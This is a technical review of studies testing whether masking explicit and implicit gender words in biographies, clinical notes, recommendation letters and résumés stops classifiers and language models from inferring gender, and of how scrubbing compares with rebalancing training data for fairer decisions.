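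| Notes and length of training | BERT | Clinical BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, one epoch | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 20 words deleted, one epoch | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 20 words deleted, ten epochs | 0.88 | 0.56 |

After one epoch (one pass through the training data), deleting the flagged words seemed to have removed the gender signal entirely, but after ten epochs BERT had recovered almost all of its performance.

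How to interpret this depends on which text the classifiers trained on, and the paper is unclear about that. The table's caption mentions a test set without the gendered words but doesn't specify the training set. The classifiers probably trained on notes with the words deleted too. Minot and colleagues describe deleting words from the whole collection of notes before splitting it into training and test sets, at least for their main method. They also conclude that deleting the 20 words doesn't stop a model from *learning* other indicators of gender. If the classifiers had trained on intact notes, the pronouns would soon have made their predictions almost perfect, and it would be odd if nine more epochs then taught them to predict gender without pronouns.

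If so, the score of −0.06 mostly reflects too little training. The classifier updated its weights once for every 48 notes, so one epoch on 1,300 notes gave it at most 27 updates. That was enough to learn what "she" and "he" indicate, but apparently not weaker cues. If training had stopped there, the 20 words would have seemed to contain all the gender information in the notes.

The 0.88 could still be too high as a measure of implicit cues. "Husband" and "wife" are not among the 18 listed words, so the classifier may have relied on them. The n2c2 collection also contains several notes for each patient. If notes about the same patient were in both the training and test sets, the classifier could have learned to link that patient's rare combination of illnesses to their gender. *Beyond Surface Cues* prevents a similar problem by keeping related stories in the same split.

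The second collection, MIMIC-III, has over two million documents about 46,520 intensive-care patients, including their recorded sex. Here Minot and colleagues chose words automatically. They ranked all words by frequency, once in notes about women and once in notes about men. If a word has rank $r_f$ in the first list and $r_m$ in the second, its contribution to the difference between the lists is proportional to

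$$\left|\frac{1}{r_f^{\alpha}}-\frac{1}{r_m^{\alpha}}\right|^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

with $\alpha=1/3$. "Husband" ranks 495th in notes about women and 5,114th in notes about men. "Grandmother" ranks 6,090th and 7,643rd. The formula gives "husband" about eight times the weight of "grandmother", which makes sense because a patient of either gender can have a grandmother. Other words near the top include "prostate", "breast", "hypothyroidism" and "flomax", a drug for prostate problems.

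They then deleted words starting from the top of the list and trained new classifiers on the remaining text. The first 268 words account for 10% of the total difference, and deleting them lowered the gender classifier's MCC from above 0.9 to about 0.2. Further deletions had much less effect. The score approached 0 only after they deleted the words that account for nearly 80% of the difference, which drastically shortened many of the notes.

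Masking a few hundred well-chosen words can therefore remove most of the signal that a newly trained classifier finds in clinical notes. This is the strongest result for masking among the retrained-classifier tests discussed here. But the n2c2 experiment shows that short training can easily make the signal look weaker than it is, so the MIMIC test is worth repeating with longer training and other encoders.

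The deletions reduced performance less on medical tasks. Minot and colleagues trained classifiers to detect the ten most common health conditions in the data. For six of them, performance held up until the deleted words accounted for about 80% of the difference between the lists. At 70%, most of the ten classifiers had lost between 5% and 40% of their original MCC. The exception was the classifier for urinary tract infection, which could no longer detect the condition. This may be because the infection is more common in women and its symptoms differ by sex, but that classifier also started with an MCC of only about 0.2. With the deletions at 50%, a simpler classifier tested on 123 conditions was relatively unaffected for most of them.

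These results probably somewhat understate the harm the deletions do. The encoders read only the first 512 tokens of a note, so when the researchers deleted words near the beginning, text from further down moved into that window and gave the classifiers new words to use. Minot and colleagues also did not try to build the best possible classifiers. Theirs had MCC scores of 0.23 to 0.67 on intact notes and may have relied mainly on a few obvious medical terms. A better system that used finer details might lose more performance.

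### Recommendation letters

The study by Alexander and colleagues comes closest to the usual plan of finding implicit cues, masking them and training a new classifier. It used 8,992 letters supporting applications to one anaesthesiology programme, 2,787 from women and 6,205 from men. The researchers had names replaced with placeholders and changed masculine words to their feminine counterparts, so every letter reads as if it were about a woman. Their list of explicit gender words is longer than most and includes "husband", "brother" and "fraternity".

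They then chose the ten highest-ranked nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender, about 60 words, and replaced them with mask tokens. They did this once with words ranked by SHAP and once with words ranked by TF-IDF, and retrained DistilBERT, RoBERTa and Llama 2 each time. For Llama 2, a text-generating model, they used an "unknown word" token instead of a mask.

| Model | Letters | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
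|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Original, names hidden | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| DistilBERT | Explicit gender words replaced | 0.633 | 0.573 | 0.577 |
| DistilBERT | SHAP words also masked | 0.597 | 0.560 | 0.550 |
| DistilBERT | TF-IDF words also masked | 0.610 | 0.570 | 0.563 |
| RoBERTa | Explicit gender words replaced | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.553 |
| RoBERTa | SHAP words also masked | 0.585 | 0.570 | 0.550 |
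| RoBERTa | TF-IDF words also masked | 0.555 | 0.540 | 0.530 |
| Llama 2 | Explicit gender words replaced | 0.612 | 0.563 | 0.561 |
| Llama 2 | SHAP words also masked | 0.690 | 0.500 | 0.408 |
| Llama 2 | TF-IDF words also masked | 0.685 | 0.497 | 0.407 |

Alexander and colleagues' two main conclusions are that considerable gender information remains after the explicit words are removed, and that the models relied heavily on the words SHAP and TF-IDF identified. The first conclusion needs better evidence than the evidence they emphasise, and the second is weakly supported.

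The paper describes DistilBERT's 63% accuracy as well above chance, but it is below the majority baseline of 69%, so balanced accuracy is the better guide. The test set has about 900 letters, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 points for balanced accuracy and 1.6 for plain accuracy. DistilBERT's balanced accuracy of 57.3% is more than four standard errors above 50%, so there is a weak signal. The abstract mentions up to 68%, which doesn't match any of these scores.

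The additional effect of masking the SHAP words is hard to distinguish from noise. DistilBERT's balanced accuracy fell by 1.3 points and its macro-F1 by 2.7. If the scores before and after this masking came from separate test sets, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.4 points. Testing on the same letters both times can make the comparison more precise, but retraining adds variation. RoBERTa's balanced accuracy rose by 2 points after the SHAP words were masked.

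Plain accuracy fell for both encoders after masking, mainly because they labelled more letters female. The accuracy, balanced accuracy and proportions of men and women in the data imply that DistilBERT's share of correctly labelled letters fell from 74% to about 66% for men and rose from 40% to about 46% for women. RoBERTa's share fell from 70% to about 61% for men and rose from 40% to about 53% for women. Since most letters are about men, labelling more letters female will usually lower accuracy even if the classifier is no worse at telling the two groups apart.

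Llama 2 shifted the opposite way when the researchers masked the SHAP words. Its accuracy rose from 61.2% to 69.0%, but its macro-F1 fell by 15 points, far more than either encoder's. A program that labelled every letter male would get the same scores, including Llama 2's balanced accuracy of exactly 0.500, so training evidently taught the model nothing useful about the masked letters. Some signal remained, because DistilBERT and RoBERTa could still find it after masking. Llama 2 may have depended on the masked words, but the unfamiliar token or the training settings could also be responsible. The AUROC would show whether the model still ranked men above women on average.

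Not all of the masked words describe applicants. Among the adjectives that TF-IDF linked to women, "identifi" had the largest difference. It looks like a fragment of IDENTIFIER, one of the placeholders that had replaced applicants' names. Women's letters may have contained more of these placeholders, perhaps because writers used the applicant's name more often, but the word comes from the anonymisation, not from describing someone as calm or compassionate.

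Alexander and colleagues also counted how often masking a word flipped DistilBERT's prediction. Their counts are averages over repeated samples, which is why some are not whole numbers:

| Word | Flips from female to male | Flips from male to female | More typical of letters about |
|---|---|---|---|
| research | 14 | 24.64 | women |
| support | 12 | 23.56 | women |
| leadership | 3 | 9.02 | women |
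| rotation | 26 | 18.26 | men |
| medicine | 17 | 23.29 | men |
| anesthesia | 13 | 20.96 | men |

If masking a word mostly changes predictions from male to female, the word had been pushing them towards male. This is true of "medicine" and "anesthesia", which are also more typical of letters about men. The first four words push predictions in the opposite direction from what their frequencies suggest. Of the ten TF-IDF words with the most uneven flip counts, only six match the direction of their frequencies, about as many as expected by chance. The classifier may use "research" differently depending on the context, or many of the flips may be noise. Either way, neither frequency nor flip count alone reliably shows how the classifier uses a word.

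Masking the SHAP words flipped even fewer predictions. Masking "liked" flipped six from female to male and almost none the other way, while masking "women" flipped two from female to male and none the other way. "Women" was still in the letters because the researchers had changed masculine words to feminine ones instead of removing both.

The study has no random-word control, so masking any 60 common words might have caused some of the small drop. Choosing the words using the full set of letters could also make the masking look more effective than it is. Both problems strengthen the case that most of the signal lay outside the masked words.

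One possible source of the remaining signal is the letters' subject matter. Alexander and colleagues grouped sentences into 251 topics and trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, only on which topics each letter contained. Its balanced accuracy was about 56%, close to that of the language models. Removing a few adjectives and nouns will often leave a sentence's topic recognisable.

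### The studies side by side

The studies use different metrics, so the table below adds a rough conversion to MCC. For the biographies, the conversion assumes the classifier is equally accurate for men and women. For the résumés, the conversion also assumes the classifier's scores for each gender follow bell curves of equal width. The letters' MCC can be calculated directly from the published precision and recall.

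| Texts | Words removed or replaced | Classifier | Before | After | After, as MCC (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, balanced by occupation (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | Subject's first name and 11 words | Recurrent network, retrained | Not reported | 68.2% accuracy | 0.36 |
| Biographies, not balanced (Jourdan) | First names and a dictionary of gendered words | RoBERTa, retrained | 99% accuracy | 90% accuracy | 0.80 |
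| Résumés without names, gendered words or hobbies (Parasurama and Sedoc) | Top 100, 10,000 or 40,000 SHAP features | BigBird, fixed | AUROC 0.82 | 0.81, 0.72 or 0.54 | 0.47, 0.32 or 0.06 |
| n2c2 clinical notes (Minot and colleagues) | 20 words | BERT, probably retrained, ten epochs | MCC 0.94 (one epoch) | MCC 0.88 | 0.88 |
| MIMIC clinical notes (Minot and colleagues) | 268 words | Clinical BERT, retrained | MCC above 0.9 | MCC about 0.2 | 0.2 |
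| Recommendation letters (Alexander and colleagues) | Explicit gender words | DistilBERT, retrained | Macro-F1 0.999 | Macro-F1 0.577 | 0.15 |
| The same letters | About 60 SHAP words as well | DistilBERT, retrained | Macro-F1 0.577 | Macro-F1 0.550 | 0.11 |

None of the studies reports clearly labelled results for both fixed and retrained classifiers on the same masked texts, so the résumé scores can't be compared directly with the others. Among the retrained classifiers, the remaining signal is weakest for the recommendation letters. This may be partly because the applicants all wanted to enter the same specialty and the list of explicit gender words was thorough. But DistilBERT also had only about 7,200 letters to learn from, compared with Jourdan's 280,000 biographies, and might have detected more signal in a larger collection. The table therefore can't show that recommendation letters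 contain less gender information than biographies.

Removing explicit gender words lowered classifier performance much more than removing implicit cues. In the letters, replacing the explicit words lowered macro-F1 by 42 points, and masking the best implicit cues lowered it by less than 3 more. In the résumés, masking the first 100 SHAP features changed the score by 0.01. Masking 268 words in the MIMIC notes caused a large drop, but those words included pronouns and family words as well as medical terms, and the published scores don't show how much each group contributed, so this result is not a counterexample.

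All of these texts are in English, where a short list covers most explicit gender words. In German, many ordinary job titles also indicate gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), a study of model-written German résumés, therefore changes both *Kaufmann* (businessman) and *Kauffrau* (businesswoman) to *Kauf-mann/-frau* before testing what a classifier can infer. It also removes very common words and reduces the others to their dictionary forms. These steps could delete some stylistic cues that a real résumé would still contain, so a low score after them would not prove that a classifier can't infer gender from the résumés an employer receives.

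## Why does the signal survive the masking?

The words on a masking list are usually the strongest cues in the texts, but a classifier retrained without them may lose little accuracy. One reason is that many weak cues together can be as informative as a few strong ones.

### Many weak cues add up

Suppose half of a collection's texts are about women and half are about men, and a certain word appears in 30% of the texts about women and 25% of those about men. The most accurate classifier that uses only this word labels a text "female" when the word is present and "male" when it is absent. It correctly labels 30% of the texts about women and 75% of those about men, or 52.5% overall.

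Now suppose there are $n$ such words, and that within each gender they occur independently of one another. The best classifier counts how many of them a text contains. The average count is $0.30n$ for women and $0.25n$ for men, with a standard deviation of about $0.446\sqrt{n}$. The gap between the averages grows with $n$ but the spread only with $\sqrt{n}$, so the two groups move apart as words are added. Accuracy is approximately

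$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.05\,n}{2\times0.446\sqrt{n}}\right)\approx\Phi\big(0.056\sqrt{n}\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean.

| Words left in the texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 20 | 60% |
| 100 | 71% |
| 300 | 83% |
| 400 | 87% |

Masking 100 of 400 such words lowers accuracy from 87% to 83%. Getting it down to 60% would take 380 masked words.

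Real cues differ in strength, and masking the strongest first can still leave most of the signal. If ten stronger words are added to the 400 weak ones, and each of the ten appears in 40% of women's texts and 25% of men's, each is about as informative as eight weak words. Any good attribution method should rank these ten at the top, but they raise accuracy only from 87% to 89%, so masking them all lowers it by just two points. Parasurama and Sedoc found a similar pattern in résumés, where removing the top 100 features changed the AUROC by 0.01.

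*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), makes the same point with browsing histories. Visiting pinterest.com was slightly more common among women in the United States. A single visit is weak evidence of a person's gender, but a history with many such sites can reveal it.

Words in real texts are not independent, however. "Surgeon" and "surgery" tend to occur together, so the second adds little once a classifier has seen the first. If every pair of words has the same correlation $\rho$ within each gender, $n$ words are worth only

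$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes a large difference. The 400 weak words are then worth 80 independent ones, and accuracy is 69% instead of 87%. But the signal also becomes harder to mask. The 300 words left after masking 100 are still worth 75, so accuracy falls by only about half a point.

The choice of words to mask also matters. Suppose the 400 words belong to 40 topics of ten words each, and the words of a topic always appear together. The classifier then has 40 independent cues and an accuracy of about 64%. Masking 100 words spread evenly over the topics does not change the accuracy, because every topic still has seven or eight words left. Masking all 100 words in ten topics lowers it to 62%.

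Correlation between words can also increase the signal. If each applicant mentions only one hobby, "ballet" and "netball" will rarely appear in the same résumé, so a classifier can use them to infer the gender of more applicants than if the same people mentioned both.

### Other words take over

Orgad and colleagues looked for these substitutes in scrubbed biographies. They trained a logistic regression to predict gender from the words in each biography, deleted the ten words with the most weight for each gender, and trained a new model on what was left. They repeated this several times, with five random seeds. The most important words included "husband", "women", "nurse", "children", "reading", "spanish" and "justice" for women, and "chief", "companies", "computer", "sports", "theory" and "software" for men.

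"Husband" came first for women, even though the paper gives it as an example of a scrubbed word. Many of the other words indicate an occupation. Orgad and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure using only biographies of nurses:

| Words that predict a female nurse | Words that predict a male nurse |
|---|---|
| husband, women, midwife, providing, book, includes, joining, faculty | holds, emergency, vanderbilt, forces, registered, mental, assistant, president |

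They conclude that wording differs between women and men even within a profession, but some of these words seem to reflect differences in specialty rather than wording. "Midwife", "emergency" and "mental" probably indicate what kind of nursing a person does, and "forces" may refer to military service.

The paper does not report accuracy for each round of deletion, so the experiment shows that substitutes exist but not how quickly the signal fades as an editor removes them.

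According to *Classification*, a classifier trained without a sensitive attribute ends up essentially equivalent to one trained with it, because the other features redundantly encode the attribute. This claim is too strong for short biographies, where scrubbing lowers accuracy considerably. It fits longer texts better, such as the clinical notes on which BERT recovered most of its performance after ten epochs.

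### Replacements can become cues

Neutral wording can create new cues. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, language models wrote German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles. The researchers combined each profile with 40 names, so the résumés for men and women described the same qualifications. They then removed the names, neutralised gendered nouns and trained a logistic regression on the résumés. On profiles it had not seen, the classifier identified the gender of the original name in 82.5% of ChatGPT's résumés, 87.7% of Gemini's and 67.0% of those by a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, compared with 50% by chance.

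The most reliable cue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which all three models used more for women. ChatGPT more often called men *Fachmann*. The editing procedure changed *Fachmann* and its feminine form *Fachfrau* to *Fach-mann/-frau* but did not change *Fachkraft*. A classifier could therefore still identify the résumés that had originally contained a gendered noun, which in ChatGPT's case were mostly men's. Replacing all three words with the same term would have removed this cue.

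The signal in ChatGPT's résumés was unusually concentrated, with the classifier using about five words on average, so masking might work better on these résumés than on human writing. However, the training procedure favoured short word lists, so other words may also have held some signal. The same method does not find a signal in every comparison, as it could barely tell German from Turkish names, with accuracies of 50.0% to 52.1%.

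Saran and George, in their 2026 student report from the University at Buffalo, found a replacement cue in English. They used two sets of Wikipedia biographies and one of New York Times obituaries, and edited the texts in three steps:

1. Change titles such as "Mr." and "Mrs." to "Mx."
2. Change gendered pronouns to forms of "they".
3. Replace the subject's name with "This person", and gendered nouns with neutral ones.

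They trained a bag-of-words model (a logistic regression on word counts) and BERT to predict gender, and also asked Llama 2 to guess it without any training for the task. These are the accuracies after all three steps:

| Texts | Always "male" | Bag of words | BERT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBios, 728,321 texts | 83% | 86.5% | 88.2% | 82.8% |
| Wikipedia biographies, 99,994 texts | 70% | 92.7% | 87.7% | Not reported |
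| Obituaries, 26,661 texts | 82% | 89.2% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

Always answering "male" on WikiBios would score 83%, slightly more than Llama 2's 82.8%, which the report describes as well above chance. Even BERT's 88.2% is hard to interpret, because a classifier could reach it while labelling more than two thirds of the women as men. The second set of biographies gives clearer evidence, because both trained models beat the majority baseline there by at least 17 points.

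The trained models scored 0.1 to 5.5 points higher after the first step than they did later. The report is inconsistent about whether the first step had already removed the pronouns, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from removing them.

In the bag-of-words model for WikiBios, where negative weights point to women, "actress" had a weight of −26.3 before the nouns were replaced, and "performer" had a weight of −6.5 afterwards. (The table also lists a small masculine weight for "performer", but a model like this needs only one weight per word, so the exact number is doubtful.) Saran and George think that the model learned to treat "performer" as a stand-in for "actress". But "performer" also replaced "actor", and the model had no way to distinguish the two. A simpler explanation is that acting was more common among the women in the data than among the men, which would make "performer"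 an occupational cue, like "nurse".

### Masks can give the word away

If one gender's texts contain more of the listed words, the number of mask tokens becomes a cue to gender. Suppose women's letters contain 13 masks on average and men's 10, with a standard deviation of 4 for both. A classifier that only counts masks would be right about 65% of the time. The placeholders for names in Alexander and colleagues' letters may have worked this way.

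The position of a mask can also reveal gender. In "the first ___ to chair the department", the missing word is much more likely to be "woman" than "man", because writers seldom remark on the first man to do something. Masking both "husband" and "wife" hides the spouse's gender, but the mask may still show that a spouse was mentioned, which may happen more often when writing about one gender.

One can measure how much signal the masks themselves carry by replacing every unmasked word with the same filler and training a classifier on the result. This classifier can use only the number and position of the masks and the length of the text. Comparing it with a classifier that gets only the length would show how much of the score comes from the masks. Deleting the words instead avoids visible masks but can still leave recognisable gaps in the grammar.

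### Context changes what a word indicates

Words can also carry a signal only in certain phrases. Saran and George counted the phrases in which "air" appeared in the obituaries, after they had neutralised titles and pronouns:

| Phrase | Men's obituaries | Women's obituaries | Men per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| air force | 782 | 11 | 71 |
| air corps | 143 | 2 | 72 |
| fresh air | 61 | 29 | 2.1 |
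| on the air | 44 | 38 | 1.2 |

They describe uses such as "fresh air" as much more balanced. But the collection has about 4.6 obituaries of men for every one of a woman, so a phrase equally common in both would appear about 4.6 times in men's obituaries for every time in women's. Adjusted for this imbalance, "air force" is about 16 times as common in men's obituaries, while "fresh air" is about twice as common in women's and "on the air" about four times as common in women's.

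"Air" therefore points to men in some phrases and to women in others. A single-word bag-of-words model must give it one weight, which here mostly reflects the military uses. An encoder can treat the phrases differently. Masking "air" everywhere removes some evidence for each gender but may not hide "air force", since a reader can easily fill the gap in "joined the ___ force in 1942".

Saran and George recommend removing military phrases instead of a single word. That hides more, but "pilot", "squadron" or "served" may still reveal the person's military career. Removing all of these words would also remove that career from the text.

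Words about family and career both seem to influence the classifier in the obituaries. Saran and George took the tokens with the largest SHAP values in 200 obituaries and sorted them into categories. Family relationships made up 34% of these tokens for women and 18% for men, while academic or military terms made up 7% for women and 22% for men. But the texts still contained words such as "wife" and "daughter", so part of the difference comes from explicit gender words.

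### Style without vocabulary

Even masking every word would leave some information, such as word length and punctuation. Van der Goot, Ljubešić and colleagues (2018), in *Bleaching Text*, tested how well such features predict the gender of Twitter users in five languages. They replaced each word with codes for its length, frequency, punctuation, capitalisation and pattern of vowels and consonants. "Lunch!", for example, has a length code of 06 and the letter pattern CVCCCO, where O stands for any character that is not a letter. They then trained a linear classifier on sequences of these codes, using 200 tweets per person.

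The classifier using masked text averaged 68.7% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for one using the actual words and 50% for guessing. The gap was smaller in English, where the accuracies were 66.1% and 69.3%. Emoji were among the best predictors of women, and quotation marks and question marks were among the best predictors of men.

The codes still reveal some vocabulary. Five letter patterns in a row may identify a common phrase, and in French the feminine form of an adjective is often one letter longer (*contente* instead of *content*). But the signal partly carried over between languages. When van der Goot and colleagues trained on four languages and tested on the fifth, the codes averaged 63.9% accuracy, compared with 56.3% for the words.

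These results concern the author's gender, so they are more relevant to cover letters than to reference letters. Biographies and letters also have few emoji and are much shorter than 200 tweets. On a sample of 200 Dutch users, the classifier's accuracy fell from 72.0% with 200 tweets per person to 49.5% with 20. Some of the drop occurred because the classifier was trained on the longer samples, but retraining it on 20 tweets per person helped only slightly. Style alone therefore probably reveals little about the author's gender in a single short text, though it could add to the other weak cues.

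### Language models as readers

A retrained classifier needs thousands of labelled texts to find the remaining cues, but a large language model has already learned many associations between gender and jobs, hobbies and places, and can use them without any training on the masked texts.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested this on résumés without names. They generated 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with a gender and an ethnic group. These are the macro-F1 scores of one model, Gemini 3 Flash, at inferring gender as they added each category:

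| Information in the résumé | Macro-F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| Qualifications and work experience only | 0.47 |
| Languages added | 0.47 |
| Activities added | 0.77 |
| Volunteering added | 0.86 |
| Hobbies added | 0.98 |

The rise shows how cues add up, but the fixed order makes it impossible to say which category was most informative. The final score is probably much higher than it would be for real résumés, because Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped details, such as building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women. People who read the résumés did almost as well as the model, with an F1 of 0.96. In the real résumés that Parasurama and Sedoc studied, by contrast, removing hobbies made no further difference to a simple classifier.

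Llama 2's explanations suggest what knowledge a language model might use to infer gender. Saran and George grouped 1,200 of them by their wording. The largest group, 28%, relied on occupational stereotypes, and 19% relied on when and where the person lived. One explanation was that a player in the Russian second division was probably a man because women's football is less common there. Another 21% of the explanations relied on parts of names that the editing had missed, so some of the remaining signal came from incomplete editing. The explanations may not reflect how the model inferred gender, but they suggest cues for an editor to check.

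Personal information other than gender can also survive redaction, as medical records show. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, trained BERT on 222,949 hospital notes to predict which part of New York a patient lived in. The AUROC was 0.83 on the original notes and 0.78 after software had removed names, addresses and other identifiers. With only the diagnosis, it was 0.59. So most of the signal came from text that the software was never meant to remove.

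Jiang and colleagues also predicted patients' sex from the redacted notes with over 99.7% accuracy. They do not report that pronouns or other gendered words were removed, so this result is not evidence about masking gender.

Anyone releasing masked texts should therefore test them with a language model as well as a retrained classifier. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) does this by prompting a model, before and after anonymisation, to infer the author's gender, age and other attributes from the text's meaning, context and style.

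A language model may not need gender cues to infer the gender of someone in a published biography. It might identify the person from the career described, which masking gendered words would not prevent, and use what it learned about them in training. Similarly, Claude Opus 5.5 could often name an author of a research paper from the title and abstract.

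## Does masking make later decisions fairer, and do other remedies do better?

Masking gendered words usually makes a later classifier treat men and women somewhat more alike, but the improvement tends to be small, and rebalancing the training data can do more. Hiding gender is a separate goal from making fair decisions, because a classifier's vectors can contain gender information that it doesn't use, and a classifier with only faint gender cues can still favour men in some occupations and women in others.

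### What scrubbing did to the occupation gaps

De-Arteaga and colleagues measured fairness in each occupation as the percentage of women the classifier correctly identified minus the percentage of men it correctly identified. Their word-count classifier, trained on intact biographies, correctly identified 54.5% of female surgeons and 71% of male surgeons. If a recruiter contacted only the surgeons it correctly identified, women would make up 11.6% of those contacted, compared with 14.6% of all the surgeons.

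The smaller the share of women in an occupation, the worse the classifier did on the women in it than on the men, with a correlation of 0.85. Scrubbing lowered the correlation to 0.74. For a classifier that averages word vectors, it fell from 0.86 to 0.71, and for a recurrent network, from 0.82 to 0.74. Accuracy stayed roughly the same and the gaps between women and men shrank, but some remained very large.

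Gaps like these can compound. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated repeated rounds in which the people recognised in one round become the candidates for the next. With the surgeon rates above held constant, women's share would fall to about 1% after ten rounds. Real professions also take in newcomers, so the simulation shows how gaps can compound but is not a forecast.

### Why balanced training data did more

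A correlation doesn't show how large the gaps are, since halving every gap would leave it unchanged. Orgad and colleagues report both the correlation and the total size of the gaps for RoBERTa. They compared scrubbing with two ways of giving each occupation equal numbers of women and men in the training data. Subsampling discards biographies of the more common gender, and oversampling repeats those of the less common one. The average gaps below are their totals divided by 28 occupations:

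| Training biographies | Correlation | Average gap (points) | Correlation, new output layer | Average gap, new output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 8.5 | 0.78 | 8.9 |
| Scrubbed | 0.70 | 7.2 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| Oversampled | 0.73 | 7.7 | 0.81 | 9.3 |
| Subsampled | 0.32 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 7.7 |

Subsampling worked best, although a probe could read gender from that encoder almost as easily as from the original one. To see why, suppose a biography fits two occupations equally well apart from the person's gender. One is surgery, where 14.6% are women, and the other is half women. The odds of "surgeon" against the other occupation are then

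$$\frac{0.146}{0.5}\approx0.29\ \text{for a woman},\qquad\frac{0.854}{0.5}\approx1.71\ \text{for a man}$$

A classifier that learns these odds gives the woman a 23% probability of being a surgeon and the man 63%, on otherwise identical text. In balanced data both ratios are 1, so gender no longer helps predict occupation and training doesn't push the output layer to give it weight. Scrubbing leaves the imbalance in place and only makes gender harder to infer, so using whatever cues remain still improves the classifier's predictions.

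The last two columns of the table show what happened when Orgad and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a new output layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. The correlation for the subsampled model went from 0.32 back up to 0.70. Its [CLS] vector had contained gender all along, and the unbalanced data made that information useful again. The scrubbed model barely changed, which fits the finding that its vectors held much less gender information. (The paper's summary table disagrees with its full results on some other metrics, but not on these correlations.)

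Another experiment confirms how much the output layer matters. Orgad and colleagues trained only an output layer on top of an unchanged pretrained RoBERTa. With the original biographies, the correlation was 0.84 and the average gap was 11.0 points. Subsampling the biographies lowered these to 0.16 and 5.8 points, while scrubbing left them almost unchanged, at 0.81 and 11.3 points.

A company that downloads a supposedly debiased encoder and trains its own output layer on unbalanced data may bring back most of the bias. Balancing the data requires gender labels, which many employers don't have, and subsampling discards data.

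### Swapping gender words in the training data

Counterfactual augmentation adds a second copy of every training text with the gender words swapped, so that "she" and "he" appear equally often in each occupation. Chen and colleagues compared it with subsampling and with reweighting, which keeps all the biographies but makes some count more. The weight for a person of gender $g$ in occupation $y$ is

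$$\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}=\frac{P(g)}{P(g\mid y)}$$

If 46% of all biographies but only 14.6% of surgeons' biographies are about women, each female surgeon's biography gets a weight of about 3.2 and each male surgeon's a weight of about 0.6. Women then make up 46% of the total weight in surgery, as in every other occupation.

These are the results for BERT, in percentage points. Both gaps are root mean squares over the occupations, so large gaps count more than they would in a plain average:

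| Training method | Gap between real women and men | Gap from swapping gender words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 1.5 | 95.6% |
| Augmentation | 6.5 | 0.1 | 95.7% |
| Subsampling | 5.3 | 0.6 | 95.0% |
| Reweighting | 4.6 | 0.4 | 95.5% |
| Reweighting and augmentation | 4.6 | 0.1 | 95.8% |

Augmentation nearly eliminated the effect of swapping "she" and "he" but only reduced the gap between real women and men from 7.5 to 6.5, a drop about the size of the variation between training runs. A small drop is expected because a swapped copy of a nurse's biography still contains all the implicit cues of the original.

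Reweighting reduced both gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, which makes it the most attractive of these methods for biographies, but it isn't reliably better elsewhere. Ordinary BERT's detection rate for toxic comments was 2.3 points higher when their gender words were feminine than when they were masculine. That difference rose to between 4.6 and 5.2 points after subsampling, oversampling or reweighting, and fell to about 1 point or less when these methods were combined with augmentation.

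### Redacted notes can carry a bias forward

The labels in the biographies were people's real occupations, but in many applications the labels are earlier human decisions, which may be biased. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for race in nursing notes.

They used notes on 28,032 patients at a Boston hospital and 29,807 at a New York hospital, who had all reported their race as Black or White. They deleted explicit terms such as "African-American" and "Caucasian" from both sets of notes, and also deleted neighbourhoods and other place information that could reveal race from the New York notes. Classifiers given all of a patient's notes together could still predict race, with an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston AUROC to 0.73.

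Some of the cues were illnesses that are more common among Black patients, such as sickle cell disease. Others had no obvious medical explanation. "Reddened", "bruising" and "pale" pointed to White patients, although nurses should record these signs for everyone. "Husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women.

Adam and colleagues then simulated a biased treatment decision. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults from the Boston data and randomly gave half of them a fictional condition that called for treatment. They also invented past treatment decisions that favoured White patients. With a bias of 10 points, for example, 80% of eligible White patients received the treatment but only 70% of eligible Black patients. They trained a logistic regression to predict these decisions from the condition and the redacted notes.

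When the bias in the training data was 10 points, the model recommended treatment about 3 points less often for Black patients. When it was 30 points, the difference was nearly 10. The model reproduced about a third of the bias, even though it was never given the patients' race. Because the treatment decisions were invented, the notes could help predict them only by revealing race. In a real hospital, the notes would also contain medical reasons for treatment, so the share of the bias that a model reproduces could be quite different.

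The simulation also shows that balancing race across the whole dataset is not enough. It had equal numbers of Black and White patients overall, but not among the eligible patients who had received the treatment, so race still helped the model predict treatment. Balancing race within each treatment decision, separately for eligible and ineligible patients, would remove that advantage, much as Orgad and colleagues balanced gender within each occupation.

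### When a person reads the masked text

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the race of ten patients, five Black and five White, from one redacted note per patient. The physicians were right 54% of the time and described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses.

The physicians' results can't be compared directly with the model's, because its AUROC of 0.83 came from all of a patient's notes together, while the physicians saw a single note. The researchers also picked four notes that a model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two on which it was unsure, so the model would have done no better than chance on these ten. Still, the survey suggests that redaction can hide race from a physician reading one note, which may be enough if the physician makes the decision without help from a model.

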